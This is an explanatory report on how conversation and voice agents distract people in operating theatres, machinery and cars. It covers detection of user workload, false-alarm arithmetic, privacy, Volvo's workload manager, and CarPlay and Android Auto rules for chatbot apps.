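Surgery has no equivalent of the cockpit voice recorder in routine use, so researchers have mostly watched operations in person and counted distractions. *El impacto de las distracciones en el quirófano sobre el estrés* (Wheelock, Suliman and colleagues, 2015), a Spanish version of a paper from the *Annals of Surgery*, covers 90 general operations at a London hospital. A surgeon and a behavioural scientist watched each operation, recorded every distraction and rated the teamwork. Afterwards, the operating surgeon, the scrub nurse and the anaesthetist rated their own workload and stress.

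Distractions occurred in 88 of the 90 operations, with an average of 10.9 per operation. The average operation lasted 46 minutes, so there was about one distraction every four minutes. The paper gives an hourly rate of about half that, which doesn't fit its other figures. Keogh and Laski (2021), in *A Concern for Intraoperative Distractions and Interference*, found a similar frequency in Ireland, with 855 distractions in 46 operations, or one every five and a half minutes.

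In London, the most common distraction was someone coming in from outside, and 81 percent of these visits were unnecessary. Conversation unrelated to the case came next. Equipment problems, usually a missing item or the wrong one, were less common but disrupted the work most.

Teams chatted more when workload was low. For example, the more the nurses chatted, the lower the workload that surgeons reported, though the link was weak (a correlation of −0.28, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This suggests that teams, like considerate passengers, partly adjust their talk to the work. But the more unrelated conversation surgeons started, the worse their teamwork scores were, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.58. Wheelock and colleagues suggest that chat may make people less aware of what the rest of the team needs. Or surgeons who lead their teams poorly may chat more. The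 study tested many correlations, some of which could have arisen by chance, and it didn't measure patient outcomes.

AHRQ PSNet's *Are operating room distractions, interruptions and disruptions associated with performance* (2021), from a US government patient-safety website, summarises McMullan and colleagues' review of 27 studies. The review found that distractions were associated with longer operations, surgical errors, infections and fewer safety checks. Distractions may contribute to these problems, but difficult operations may also lead to more distractions, because they last longer, need more equipment and bring more people into the room.

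Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who gets distracted. In these experiments, intermittent sounds and mental tasks can significantly impair surgical performance, while visual distractions do less. The effect depends on how difficult the task is. Distraction slowed inexperienced people but not experienced ones, who may cope better or may compensate less. The greater interference from sound is a reason for caution about voice agents. Speech helps a driver because her eyes are busy, but a surgeon in a noisy room may find a short line of text on a monitor less disruptive.

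A conversational agent would add another voice to an operating room that is often already noisy. In *Identification of the Relationship Between Health Professionals’ Managerial Attitudes and Distractions*, a surgical technician described alarms and constantly ringing phones, and said, "you try to focus on something, but you just can't."

*Distractions in the operating theatre* reports that when something disrupted one team member, the others often failed to respond in a way that protected the work. So an agent talking to a surgeon shouldn't assume that somebody else is watching the patient.

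### Borrowing the rule for surgery

Anaesthesia looks like the easiest place to apply the sterile cockpit idea, because putting a patient to sleep (induction) resembles takeoff and waking the patient (emergence) resembles landing. Broom and colleagues (2011) measured noise and interruptions during 30 anaesthetics. Noise averaged 46 decibels at induction and 58 at emergence, when people also came and went far more often. In 28 of the 30 cases, staff held conversations unrelated to the procedure during emergence. The surgeon and nurses had nearly finished their work by then, but the anaesthetist was starting a phase that needed concentration.

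*Distractions during critical phases of anaesthesia for caesarean section*, a later study by Jenkins, Wilkinson and colleagues, including Broom, took the same approach to 30 caesareans. Distractions also occur during induction. In 37 filmed inductions for urgent surgery, at least one distracting event was under way 39.5 percent of the time, and distractions worsened the patient's care in a fifth of the cases.

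The American Society of Anesthesiologists has taken up the idea and recommends that teams define "no-interruption zones" for critical times, including induction, emergence, critical stages of surgical dissection and the "time-out", a pause in which the team checks the patient and the procedure. A tutorial from the World Federation of Societies of Anaesthesiologists, WFSA (2023), also reserves silence for critical situations, but notes that some distractions help teamwork and relieve boredom.

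The main objection is that members of an operating team are busy at different times, depending on their jobs, whereas two pilots flying the same aircraft are busy at roughly the same times. Wheelock and colleagues suggest that nurses may be busiest while preparing for the case, anaesthetists at induction and when removing the breathing tube, and surgeons during the operation. They took only one workload rating per person per case, so they couldn't test this. But Wadhera and colleagues (2010) found that workload in heart surgery peaked at different times for different team members. If everyone had to be quiet whenever anyone was busy, there might be little time left to talk.

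A surgical team cannot work in silence, because much of its talk is necessary. A surgeon has to ask for instruments, and an anaesthetist has to warn of falling blood pressure. Banning only unnecessary talk avoids this problem in principle, but people would have to decide what is necessary when they have the least attention to spare.

Wadhera's team therefore changed how surgical staff talked instead of trying to stop them talking. They identified eight critical events during cardiopulmonary bypass, when a machine does the work of the heart and lungs, and gave the staff fixed wording for each. They observed 18 operations before the change and 16 after. Communication breakdowns fell from 11.5 to 7.3 per operation. Exchanges rose from 35.1 to 46.8 per operation, though this increase could have been due to chance, so the staff probably didn't talk less. There was about one breakdown for every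 six exchanges after the change, compared with one for every three before. The study had no comparison group, and the staff knew about the new protocol, so some of the improvement may have come from being watched. The study didn't measure patients' recovery.

Still, structured speech is a better model for a surgical agent than silence. The agent could speak at agreed steps, in a fixed form, and name the person it is addressing. That wouldn't fully solve the problem of team members being busiest at different times, because a message to the anaesthetist over a loudspeaker also reaches the surgeon. Separate earpieces would help, but then the surgeon might miss something she would have overheard and acted on.

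*An Assessment of the Impact of Flow Disruptions on Mental Workload* found that most disruptions during a type of kidney stone surgery happened while the surgeon was breaking up the stone, which demands intense attention. This is often the longest phase, so it would have the most disruptions even if they came at a constant rate. A hospital deciding when an agent should keep quiet needs to know how many disruptions happen per minute in each phase and how much harm each one could do.

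### Cranes, forklifts, tractors and factory machines

There is little evidence on machinery. Researchers have studied drivers through simulator experiments and filmed journeys, but there is nothing comparable for machine operators. Few machines carry a voice recorder, so after an accident investigators may have only witnesses' memories of who was talking. The case for restraint therefore rests mostly on theory, driving research and what each machine requires of its operator.

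Cranes are a partial exception, because crane operators often depend on speech. An operator who can't see the load relies on directions from a signal person, sometimes by radio. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) bars operators from activities that divert their attention, including phone use, but allows phones for signalling. It also requires each spoken signal to give, in order, the movement and its direction, the distance or speed, and the movement again with a command to stop. An operator who loses contact with the signal person has to stop the lift.

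This resembles the protocol that Wadhera's team introduced in surgery, and it also gives silence a definite meaning. An agent should stay off the signal person's channel, because its talk could drown out a command to stop, or make the operator think the link is still working when the signal person has gone quiet.

The findings on hazards missed by car drivers probably also apply to forklift drivers, who steer among people on foot, often with a load that blocks part of their view. But warehouse traffic is slower than road traffic and follows more predictable routes, and forklift drivers stop often to pick up and put down loads. Those stops look like good moments for an agent to speak, provided it finishes before the driver reverses.

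A tractor driver has to watch the ground ahead and the equipment behind, and may have a system that steers for her. On a long, straight row, boredom may be a greater danger than distraction, and the results on tired drivers suggest that some conversation could help. At the end of each row, she has to lift the equipment and turn, so the agent should be quiet. Nobody seems to have established how strongly conversation affects either part of the job.

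Factory machines vary more in how much they depend on the worker's attention. A press whose guard stops it when someone reaches in protects even a distracted worker, while someone feeding material into an unguarded saw relies on her own attention. Unlike a driver or pilot, a factory worker can often stop the machine, so an agent with a long answer could offer to give it once the machine has stopped. This would be safer than judging whether she can listen while the blade is turning, though a worker with a quota to meet may be reluctant to stop.

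### Voice agents at work

Developers have begun to build language-model agents for these settings, but an agent can work as designed and still be unsafe. *Surgical Agent Orchestration Platform for Voice-directed Patient Data Interaction* (2025) describes an assistant for surgeons whose hands and eyes are occupied while they operate through a robot. The surgeon can use voice commands to call up clinical records, move through scans or rotate a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy on the surgical video. The developers tested it with 240 voice commands and reported high success rates, even when commands were ambiguous or transcribed incorrectly.

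That test measures whether commands work, not whether a surgeon who is rotating a model notices bleeding later than one who isn't. Reliability matters for attention, since earlier voice systems distracted drivers more when they made more errors. But surgeons may also use a reliable agent more, and each request puts something new on the same screen the surgeon needs for the operation.

There is too little evidence to say how talking to an assistant affects pilots' attention to the aircraft or factory workers' attention to the machine. The crash near Miami shows why a trial has to measure this directly. An agent could have answered every question about the landing-gear light correctly while the aircraft descended into the Everglades. A useful cockpit trial would include an unexpected loss of height during such a conversation and measure how long the pilots take to notice. A forklift trial could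 do the same with a dummy pedestrian that moves into the vehicle's path while the driver is asking about the next load.

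## How well an agent can tell that the user is busy

An agent can hold back in a demanding moment only if it recognises one. Pilots can tell from an altimeter when the sterile period starts, but a driver's agent has to rely on indirect signs. These include features of the task, such as the car's speed or a junction ahead, and signs from the driver, such as where she is looking or her heartbeat. Researchers report accuracies from about 74 to 94 percent for their best detectors, but the highest figure depends on a generous definition of a good moment. Detectors also often do worse in settings they weren't trained on.

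### The car and the road

Speed, steering and braking are the easiest signs to collect, because the car already measures them many times a second. *Interrupting Drivers for Interactions* (Kim, Choi et al., 2018) tested how well they show whether a driver is busy. Twenty-nine drivers in South Korea drove a test car on public roads for about an hour while a voice repeatedly asked them to take a short memory test at one of three levels of difficulty. A moment counted as good for interrupting only if the driver corrected the steering no more often than usual for that shape of road, answered everything correctly and didn't find the test too difficult. Of 1,388 moments, 939 met all three conditions.

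Software then classified moments as good or bad using data from just before the voice spoke. It worked best with two seconds of data, so such a detector can react quickly. With drivers it had not trained on, it recognised 84 percent of the good moments and 69 percent of the bad ones. When the researchers counted only steering, it recognised 88 percent of the bad moments and misclassified fewer than 4 percent of the good ones. But steady steering doesn't show that a driver would notice a hazard.

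This is a stronger test than most because it used both real roads and unfamiliar drivers. However, the software relied on people to watch the dashcam videos and enter the manoeuvre, the number of nearby cars and their distance by hand. A real agent would need cameras and software to do that work.

The software also had information about how hard each memory test would be, and this difficulty mattered more than the manoeuvre. The share of good moments fell from 88 percent with the easiest test to 51 percent with the hardest, but only from 68 percent on straight stretches to 60 percent during lane changes. An agent can always roughly estimate how hard its own message is, so even without sensors it could avoid many bad moments by saving difficult questions for later.

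An earlier study, *Sensors Know When to Interrupt You in the Car* (Kim, Chun and Dey, 2015), reported much higher accuracy. The researchers fitted 25 drivers with four motion sensors and a chest belt, and also recorded data from their cars. Their software judged every second whether the driver was interruptible, and was right 94 percent of the time. But they counted a moment as interruptible if the driver was already doing something else, such as drinking or tuning the radio. Kim, Choi and colleagues object that drinking takes little thought, and that such activities are a major cause of crashes. The motion sensors may also have picked up the driver's arm lifting the cup. The study therefore shows that software can detect when a driver has chosen to do something else, but not that it can detect when she can safely talk.

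A map gives the most advance notice. If the driver has set a destination, the agent can use the route to anticipate a roundabout and finish its sentence before she reaches it. But many people don't use navigation on familiar routes, and a map can't predict when a cyclist will appear. Hamid and colleagues conclude from earlier research that vehicle data alone can't identify suitable moments. A road-facing camera can detect a cyclist, but only once he is in view.

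### Eyes, face and heart

Data about the road shows how hard the driving is, but not whether the driver is preoccupied with something else, such as an argument. Researchers mostly look at the driver's eyes to judge this, because people under mental load tend to move their gaze around less.

*Cognitive Load Estimation in the Wild* (Fridman, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) used video of 92 people driving on real roads while doing a task with three levels of mental load. The software identified the level from six-second clips of the eye region 86.1 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and needed no adjustment for each person. *CLERA* (Ding, Terwilliger and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later system, which some of the same researchers helped build, outperformed earlier work on estimating load and also detects blinks. A six-second delay is short enough for an agent to check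 the driver's load between sentences, but too long for it to react when a car cuts in.

Gaze can also be misleading. Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, had 29 people drive a simulator while a voice agent read out sums for them to solve. Their gaze narrowed while they were calculating, but between sums it spread out more than on drives with no sums. As a result, distraction seemed to make them look at the centre of the road slightly less on average over the whole motorway stretch. Adaptive cruise control had a larger, opposite effect, raising the share of time they looked there from 71.9 to 75.8 percent. A detector that doesn't account for cruise control could mistake a driver who has just switched it on for one who is deep in thought.

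Knowing what the driver is looking at helps an agent judge whether the driver is paying attention. A stare is a sign of attention when the driver is waiting for a traffic light to change, but may not be when it is directed at a parked car on a straight road. *EyeCue* (Zhang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) combined gaze with video of the road and classified 74.4 percent of clips correctly, in a test where half the clips showed a distracted driver. Gaze alone gave 54 percent and video alone 67.5 percent. When the researchers trained the system on some collections of driving video and tested it on another, accuracy fell to between 60 and 68 percent.

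Even these figures may overstate the system's accuracy, because nobody knew what the drivers were thinking. Two people labelled each clip as attentive or distracted by comparing the driver's gaze with the scene, so the system learned to reproduce observers' judgments. General-purpose models did worse. A method built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no training for this task, scored 48 percent, about the same as tossing a coin. Newer models may do better, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model can tell whether a driver is paying attention to the road just because it can describe the scene.

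*REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of signals from the body. The study recorded 83 people during a memory test, in a driving simulator or while playing video games, and always tested the software on people whose data it hadn't been trained on. Each score below is the chance that the software rates a random stretch of the harder task as more demanding than a random stretch of the easier one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

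| Signal | Driving | Memory test | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expression | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Eye movement | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Head rotation | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Heart (electrical activity) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Pupil size | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sweat on the skin | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Face, eyes and all body sensors | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The face was the best single signal in driving but was nearly useless in games. Pupil size worked well for everything except driving. Pupils also respond to light, which the researchers kept steady but which changes constantly on a road. The harder driving conditions included tasks such as managing a playlist, so eye and head movement may have succeeded partly because the software detected people looking at a screen.

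The system based each judgement on the previous 40 seconds, partly because changes in heart rhythm take 30 seconds or more to show. One version scored 0.74 with 5 seconds of data and 0.82 with 90 seconds. At 50 miles per hour, a car covers about 900 metres in 40 seconds, so the driver may have passed a difficult junction before the agent detects the strain. Heart signals are better suited to telling a hard journey from an easy one than to choosing when to speak during the journey.

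Detectors also transfer poorly from one kind of work to another. Software trained only on the memory test failed when Oppelt and colleagues applied it to driving, and its confidence estimates were off by about 50 percentage points. A hospital therefore can't assume that a detector built for cars will work for surgeons. A surgeon's mask would also hide much of her face, which provided the most useful signal in the driving test.

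### The user's voice

Any agent that holds a spoken conversation receives at least one signal, the user's speech. *How Reliable Are Multimodal Signals of Conversational State?* (2026) reviews research, some of it on aviation communication, which found that pitch, speaking rate and loudness change with mental load. But earlier researchers tested these signs within a single task, and didn't check whether they held across tasks or speakers. Some people always talk fast, so an agent would probably have to compare a user's speech with her own earlier speech. *Predicting Cognitive Load from Speech and Interaction Dynamics in Dyadic Conversations* (2026) uses both speech and the way two people interact as they talk to predict mental load.

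Pauses, slips and clipped replies are also plausible signs, since drivers in the passenger experiments said less when the driving got harder, but each has other explanations. A driver who takes four seconds to answer may be watching a lorry, choosing between two restaurants or delayed by a poor connection. The agent doesn't always need to know which, because it should be quiet if she is watching the lorry and has no reason to interrupt her if she is thinking about restaurants.

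The greater problem is that the agent hears a clipped reply only after it has asked the driver something, and the question has already distracted her. A driver who is listening in silence gives the agent no sign of how busy she is. Fluent speech doesn't prove that she has attention to spare, because she may be keeping up the conversation by attending less to the road.

### Background sound and words

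Background sound can show that the user is busy when their voice does not. A ticking indicator means that the driver is probably about to turn or change lanes, and a horn, a siren or a passenger shouting "watch out" is a reason for the agent to stop talking. In a cockpit or an operating theatre, an alarm could be a similar signal. But the agent can't tell from road noise whether the user is driving or is a passenger, and a siren may be two streets away.

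Which sounds reach the language model depends on how the developer built the agent. Many voice systems first turn speech into text, which loses the ticking of a car's indicator, the user's tone of voice and usually the pauses. Noise suppression may remove the ticking even when the model receives sound directly. A developer who wants the agent to stop talking when the indicator is on therefore has to check that the ticking reaches the model, then test whether the model stops talking in response.

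The user's words can be better evidence than any sensor. "Hang on, I'm merging" is hard to misinterpret and takes only a second to say. "Which exit do I want?" suggests that the user is driving, though a passenger might ask it too. "Suction, please" suggests that surgery is in progress. An older command system would have ignored such indirect remarks, but a language model can use them to infer what the user is doing.

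This information also goes out of date at different rates. "I'm driving to my sister's" may stay true for an hour, while "I'm merging" is true for perhaps ten seconds. A model given a transcript without timestamps can't tell whether the driver spoke just now or five minutes ago, so the app should timestamp each turn.

### What a chatbot on a phone doesn't receive

A chatbot that runs as an ordinary phone app normally has no access to the car's steering, brakes, indicators or cameras. The phone has location and motion sensors and may detect that it is connected to a car, but the language model receives only the data that the app passes on. The user may also have denied the app access to her location.

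Speed can help an agent tell whether the user is driving, but a phone moving at 60 miles per hour could also belong to a passenger or someone on a train. Speed also doesn't reliably show when the user is busy, since a driver waiting to turn across traffic is barely moving and needs all her attention. If her phone is lying in a cup holder, the agent can't use its camera to track her eyes.

An app might reasonably conclude from words, sound and speed that the user is probably driving, but it will rarely be able to tell that she is about to change lanes. Knowing that she is probably driving is enough to justify keeping answers short and not asking follow-up questions for the whole journey, but not enough to choose the right five seconds to speak. An agent built into the car could do better without collecting more data itself if the car signalled when the driver was busy.

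### When most flags are wrong

A detector's headline accuracy can hide how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a drive contains 1,000 moments, 5 percent of them demanding, and a detector is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds:

| | Demanding | Calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as demanding | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |

The detector catches 45 of the 50 demanding moments, but it also flags 95 calm ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32 percent, are right. Calm moments are so common that the small share it flags by mistake outnumbers all the demanding ones. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 95 percent of the time but would miss every demanding moment.

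Even when the detector works equally well on every road, the share of its flags that are correct depends heavily on how often the road is demanding. On an empty motorway where only 1 percent of moments are demanding, 8 percent of flags would be correct, compared with 79 percent in a city where 30 percent of moments are demanding.

Real detectors are often less accurate than this. At the error rates Kim, Choi and colleagues found, a detector would catch about 34 of the 50 demanding moments but also flag about 155 calm ones, so only 18 percent of its flags would be right.

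The detector can still be useful, because a false flag usually does little harm. If the agent waits at every flag, it delays 140 messages to keep 45 out of demanding moments. This is worthwhile if speaking at a bad moment does more than about three times as much harm as waiting (140 ÷ 45 = 3.1). With the less accurate detector, the threshold is about five and a half times. In the earlier illustration, speaking in a demanding moment did 20 units of harm and delaying the restaurant answer did 0.5, a ratio of 40.

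Over 1,000 such messages, an agent that always spoke at once would do 50 × 20 = 1,000 units of harm in demanding moments. An agent that followed the detector would do 5 × 20 = 100 units of harm in the demanding moments the detector missed, and 140 × 0.5 = 70 by delaying messages. The total falls from 1,000 to 170, assuming the delayed messages reach the driver in calm moments.

The same calculation gives the opposite result for warnings. Delaying the tyre warning lost 15 units, so 140 delays would lose 2,100, while keeping 45 warnings out of demanding moments would gain only 900. Withholding a warning altogether would be worse still. Hazards also tend to appear in demanding moments, so many warnings are most useful then, and silencing them would be a mistake even with a perfect detector. *Intelligent scheduling for in-car notifications* (2017) describes a system that allows for this by queuing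 messages and releasing them according to both their urgency and the driver's estimated load.

A detector makes more mistakes with some drivers than with others. If a camera misreads a driver's face because of her glasses, it may flag her as busy for the entire journey, and she will conclude that the agent is broken. An agent with a detector that may be unreliable should therefore respond mildly to a flag. If the driver asks a question, it could give a one-sentence answer instead of none, which would limit the harm whether or not she is busy.

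### Privacy

An agent has to monitor the user constantly to notice demanding moments, and some people dislike this. Susak and colleagues describe a study of smart speakers that start conversations, in which over a quarter of participants had privacy concerns. They call this a dilemma, because the agent has to monitor drivers' activities to find good moments to speak. The data can also be sensitive. A heart sensor may reveal an illness, and a microphone that listens for sirens also records passengers. An employer could use a record of a crane operator's mental load to decide that the operator is too slow, and a microphone in an operating theatre would pick up details about a patient who can't object.

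Collecting less data would make the monitoring less intrusive. The two seconds of car data that Kim, Choi and colleagues used reveal much less about a person than her face does. In the driving test by Oppelt and colleagues, eye tracking alone scored 0.84, compared with 0.90 when they added the face and all the body sensors, so leaving out the most intrusive sensors would reduce accuracy fairly little. The car could also process the video itself, delete it immediately and send the agent only the word "busy".

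These measures don't remove the objection. Where rules already require a driver-monitoring camera, letting the agent use it adds little new recording but gives the data a new purpose, which the driver may not have agreed to. She also has to trust the company's claim that it deletes the video. The case for monitoring is strongest when the data never leave the vehicle and the driver can switch the monitoring off. If she does, the agent could give short answers for the whole trip, which requires no monitoring.

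### Relying on the agent to judge danger

If the agent usually goes quiet when the road is difficult, the driver may start to treat its voice as a sign that the road is easy. In the example, only 5 of the 860 unflagged moments are demanding, so she would nearly always be right and could easily stop checking the road herself. Some pilots have fallen into a similar habit of waiting for an automatic altitude alert before making their own call.

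The best protection is for the agent never to present its timing as a judgement about safety. It can say "after the junction" to explain a delay, because that only describes the road, but it shouldn't say "it's safe to talk now". Short answers also help. Users may still rely on the agent's timing to some extent, and a developer should weigh that against the harm from an agent that talks through every junction.

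### "Are you driving?"

An agent that isn't sure what the user is doing could ask, but the question is itself an interruption. In the South Korean study, drivers took an average of 1.8 seconds to say whether they would take the memory test, and one took 6.8 seconds. They refused only two of 1,413 requests, although about a third of the moments turned out to be bad by the researchers' definition. The drivers knew they were in an experiment, which probably made them more willing to agree, but asking "Can you talk now?" still looks like a poor way to find a good moment.

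Asking "Are you driving?" is better than asking the user to judge how much attention she can spare, because she knows whether she is driving. The answer also stays true for a while, so the agent needs to ask only once, ideally before she sets off. It shouldn't ask at all if the phone is connected to a car and she has just asked for directions. If she is already on the move and the agent still can't tell whether she is driving, it can answer as it would for a driver, for example by describing one restaurant at a time. A user who isn't driving loses little by having to ask for the next one.

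## Limits built into products and required by rules

Detecting that a driver is busy helps only if the agent then stays quiet. Volvo solved a simpler version of this problem more than twenty years ago, when the interruptions were phone calls and text messages. Current rules for agents in cars mostly restrict the screen. None of the main rules limits how long an agent may talk or requires it to wait until the car is through a junction.

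### Volvo's workload manager

In 2003, Volvo Cars introduced a workload manager called the Intelligent Driver Information System (IDIS) in its S40. IDIS estimated how busy the driver was from signals already in the car's electrical system, such as acceleration, steering angle, the indicators and reverse gear. When a signal passed its threshold, IDIS held back phone calls, text messages and routine messages about the car, but it never delayed urgent safety messages.

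Demanding moments often contain short lulls, as when a driver brakes, waits and then turns. IDIS kept holding messages briefly after each signal had died down, so that a call didn't ring during the turn. A conversational agent needs the same delay, or it will start talking as soon as the steering wheel is still.

IDIS held a call for at most five seconds. If the driver was still busy then, the caller got a busy signal or went to voicemail. If the call went to voicemail, the driver later saw that she had missed it. This is safer than ordinary bounded deferral, which would have put the call through when time ran out. The limit was short because callers hang up, but an agent answering a question about restaurants could wait much longer.

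The signals IDIS used mostly reflected what the driver was already doing, so they could reveal a turn but not a cyclist ahead. Fixed thresholds also suit some drivers better than others. *Driver Profiling and Bayesian Workload Estimation Using Naturalistic Peripheral Detection Study Data* (2023) notes that some drivers have a lower workload than others under identical conditions, perhaps because they are more experienced. Volvo let drivers switch IDIS off. Its announcement of the system gave no figures on whether it prevented crashes. *Towards next generation intelligent driver information system* describes work on a successor that would manage the driver's interaction with every function in the car, which today would include a conversational agent.

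### Four places to build in restraint

A workload manager could restrain a language-model agent by cutting off its audio. This is the most dependable method because it works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. However, interrupting speech partway through a sentence is harder than delaying a phone call before it rings. If the car mutes the loudspeaker while the model keeps producing words, the conversation's record will include words the driver never heard, and the agent may then ask whether she prefers "the second one" of options she didn't hear. The manager therefore has to signal to the agent where the audio stopped.

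Muting can also silence a warning. Volvo could exempt safety messages because IDIS ranked each category of message in advance, but a language model's sentences aren't sorted into categories. The simplest solution is to leave urgent warnings to the car's own voice and chimes, which the manager never mutes.

A developer can also limit what an agent says through the prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. For example, the developer might tell the model that the user is driving, that answers should be one sentence long and that it should not ask follow-up questions. This takes little work and is a good way to control length, but it works badly for timing because a typical voice app requests a reply from the model as soon as the user stops talking. The model can't wait until the car has cleared a junction unless the app gives it the car's location and lets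 it speak later. The model may also follow the instructions less closely over a long conversation, especially if the driver keeps asking for more.

Training could make restraint a habit. Developers commonly train models by rewarding the answers that people prefer, and they could subtract a penalty for time:

reward = usefulness − λ × seconds of speech

Suppose a full comparison of three restaurants scores 8 for usefulness and takes 60 seconds, while a single recommendation scores 6 and takes 8 seconds. If λ is the penalty per second, the recommendation gets the higher net score when λ is above 2 ÷ 52, or about 0.04. A fixed λ would therefore favor either the short answer for someone planning dinner at home or the long one for someone driving in traffic. To avoid this, λ has to depend on the situation, which the training examples have to describe and ordinary transcripts don't. Too large a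 penalty would also train the model to leave out details that matter, such as that the restaurant is closed today.

Making an agent sound more natural is no substitute for these limits. *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (2026) cites an experiment by Dittrich and colleagues in which a voice assistant's conversational style affected how much it distracted drivers, and natural conversation was not necessarily safe.

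Finally, the agent can give the driver controls over its speech. It can stop when she talks over it, pause when she asks, and later resume or repeat itself. These controls are useful because they need no sensors, but the driver has to use them when she has the least attention to spare. A passenger's remark may also stop the agent by mistake. By the time the agent resumes, the rest of its answer may be out of date, for example if it concerns an exit the driver has passed. Hamid and colleagues recommend that an agent check whether a delayed message is still relevant before giving it, and it should do the same before resuming an answer.

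Pauses can also draw drivers' eyes from the road. *In-Vehicle Voice Control Interface Performance Evaluation* (Jenness, Boyle and colleagues, 2016) tested a voice system with 48 people in a driving simulator and another 48 doing a laboratory task that involved spotting objects on a collision course. When the system took longer to respond, people reacted faster on the detection response task, a sign of lower cognitive load, but they looked away from the road more. During a silent pause, drivers may look at the screen to see what is happening, and a quiet sound could reassure them instead. In *Rev up your CarPlay app*, a session for developers, Apple (2026) recommends sounds to show that an app is connecting or preparing a reply.

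A good design would combine these methods. Prompts and training can keep answers short throughout the journey, the car's signals can control their timing, and speech controls can help when both fail.

### Why agents tend to talk more

Some training instead encourages longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for length reproduced most of the improvement that training on people's preferences normally brings. The models they studied are now old and produced text rather than speech. Developers have since tried to correct this bias toward length, but people who judge answers at a desk will still tend to reward detail that a driver can't use.

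Companies also promote long conversations as a benefit. Exponent said the version of Gemini in the road test was designed to encourage them. Google's *Gemini makes the drive even smarter* recommends using Gemini Live in the car to brainstorm, learn new things and prepare for meetings, and promises to minimise distractions. Gemini reached Apple's car system in November 2026. Dnistran reported in *Google’s Gemini AI Assistant Now Works On Apple CarPlay* that it could also summarise the driver's inbox and help her rehearse what to say in a meeting. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT's Voice mode to CarPlay*, OpenAI suggests using its agent to practise languages.

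Practising a language is a poor activity for someone driving on a busy road, because recalling words and building sentences distracts a driver more than listening does. It might suit a bored driver on an empty motorway, but an agent that can't tell the two roads apart will offer the lesson on both. A company that advertises the lesson also has little commercial reason to make the agent cut it short.

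### What Apple restricts

CarPlay shows selected iPhone apps on a car's screen. Until 2026, its only voice assistant was Apple's Siri. MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Brings CarPlay Support for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* reports that Apple now allows other companies' chatbots, but users can't start them with a wake word (a phrase such as "Hey Siri"), and they can't control the car or the iPhone. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26.4 adds a new category of CarPlay apps* (2026) quotes Apple's guide, which requires these apps to start in voice mode and to answer without showing text or images. AppleInsider adds that Apple approves each app, limits it to three screens, and requires it to release the car's audio promptly after a conversation.

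MacRumors reported that ChatGPT came to CarPlay on 31 March (*OpenAI Brings ChatGPT to CarPlay for Hands-Free Voice Conversations*, 2026) and that Grok and Perplexity had joined it by May (*Google Maps for CarPlay Getting Gemini AI*, 2026).

Most of Apple's limits concern the eyes and hands:

| Limit | Likely effect on eyes and hands | Likely effect on cognitive load |
|---|---|---|
| No text or images in answers | Fewer glances | May rise, because the driver has to remember what she heard |
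| At most three screens | Less searching and tapping | Small |
| No wake word | More tapping | Small |
| No control of the car or phone | More tapping if the driver does the job by hand | Removes some requests but not conversation |
| Release the audio afterwards | None | None during the conversation |

The ban on text involves a trade-off. In the 2016 study, Jenness and colleagues found that visual feedback offset some of the cognitive load when the system often misrecognized speech. A driver who can see "Thai House, 2 miles" doesn't have to remember it, but she has to look at the screen. For a long list the ban is probably right, because some drivers take dangerously long glances. Apple does allow some text. In its *Clarification and disambiguation in voice-only mode*, an engineer tells a developer that an app can show predefined text when it needs to clarify a request.

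The missing wake word is harder to defend on safety grounds. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT in CarPlay* tells users to select the app, select a new voice chat and wait for the text on the screen to change from "Connecting" to "Listening". A driver who does this while moving has to keep checking the screen. Taps like these also drew drivers' eyes to the screen in the Gemini Live test. Users can avoid some of the tapping by turning on a setting that starts voice mode when they open the app.

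Apple comes closest to limiting mental demand in its advice on which features to offer. When a developer asks about specific driving-safety expectations in Apple's *Entitlement review and monetization*, the reply is that apps should offer features that are "meaningful to use while driving" and should not require people to handle their iPhones. Apple could use the first condition to exclude demanding conversations, but it has admitted apps whose makers promote them for brainstorming. AppleInsider reads the rules as favouring tasks over open-ended conversation, but these apps suggest that the rules allow both in practice.

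According to OpenAI, ChatGPT in CarPlay can't access maps, vehicle information or the phone's live location. It therefore can't delay a reply until the driver has passed a junction. The app can detect that it is running in CarPlay, so it can at least keep its answers short.

### Android Auto and the carmakers

Kim (2025), in *Gemini is here for Android Auto*, announced that in November 2025 Gemini would begin replacing the older Google Assistant in Android Auto, Google's equivalent of CarPlay. Agnihotri (2026), in *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*, explained that Gemini began replacing Assistant in cars with Google's software built in in April 2026.

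Google's *Car app quality* sets rules for other companies' apps. Users must be able to finish a task within five screens, buttons must respond within two seconds, and text must not scroll by itself. Notifications must be relevant to the driver's needs, so an app may announce a new message but not a new album. Games and browsers must be unusable while the car is moving. The rules set no limit on how long an app may speak and don't require it to wait for easier traffic.

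They also treat the same content differently depending on how it reaches the driver. Google bars email apps from Android Auto's messaging category because they are "long-form", yet Kim promotes Gemini's ability to find a hotel address in the driver's inbox. Hearing one address is much less distracting than reading an email, but the rules don't distinguish it from hearing a summary of twenty emails.

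Reliability remains a problem too. *Android Auto Users Aren't Happy With Gemini* (Wanjala, 2026) collected complaints that Gemini was slow and might carry out a command one day and refuse it the next. These are anecdotes, but the Utah researchers blamed Siri's high distraction rating on its inconsistency.

No carmaker appears to have published a limit on how long or when its language-model agent may speak. Manuals offer general warnings instead. Volvo Cars' *Driver distraction* tells owners never to use a device in a way that distracts them from driving safely, which leaves drivers to judge how much attention the device takes, though they may not notice.

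### Laws and safety ratings

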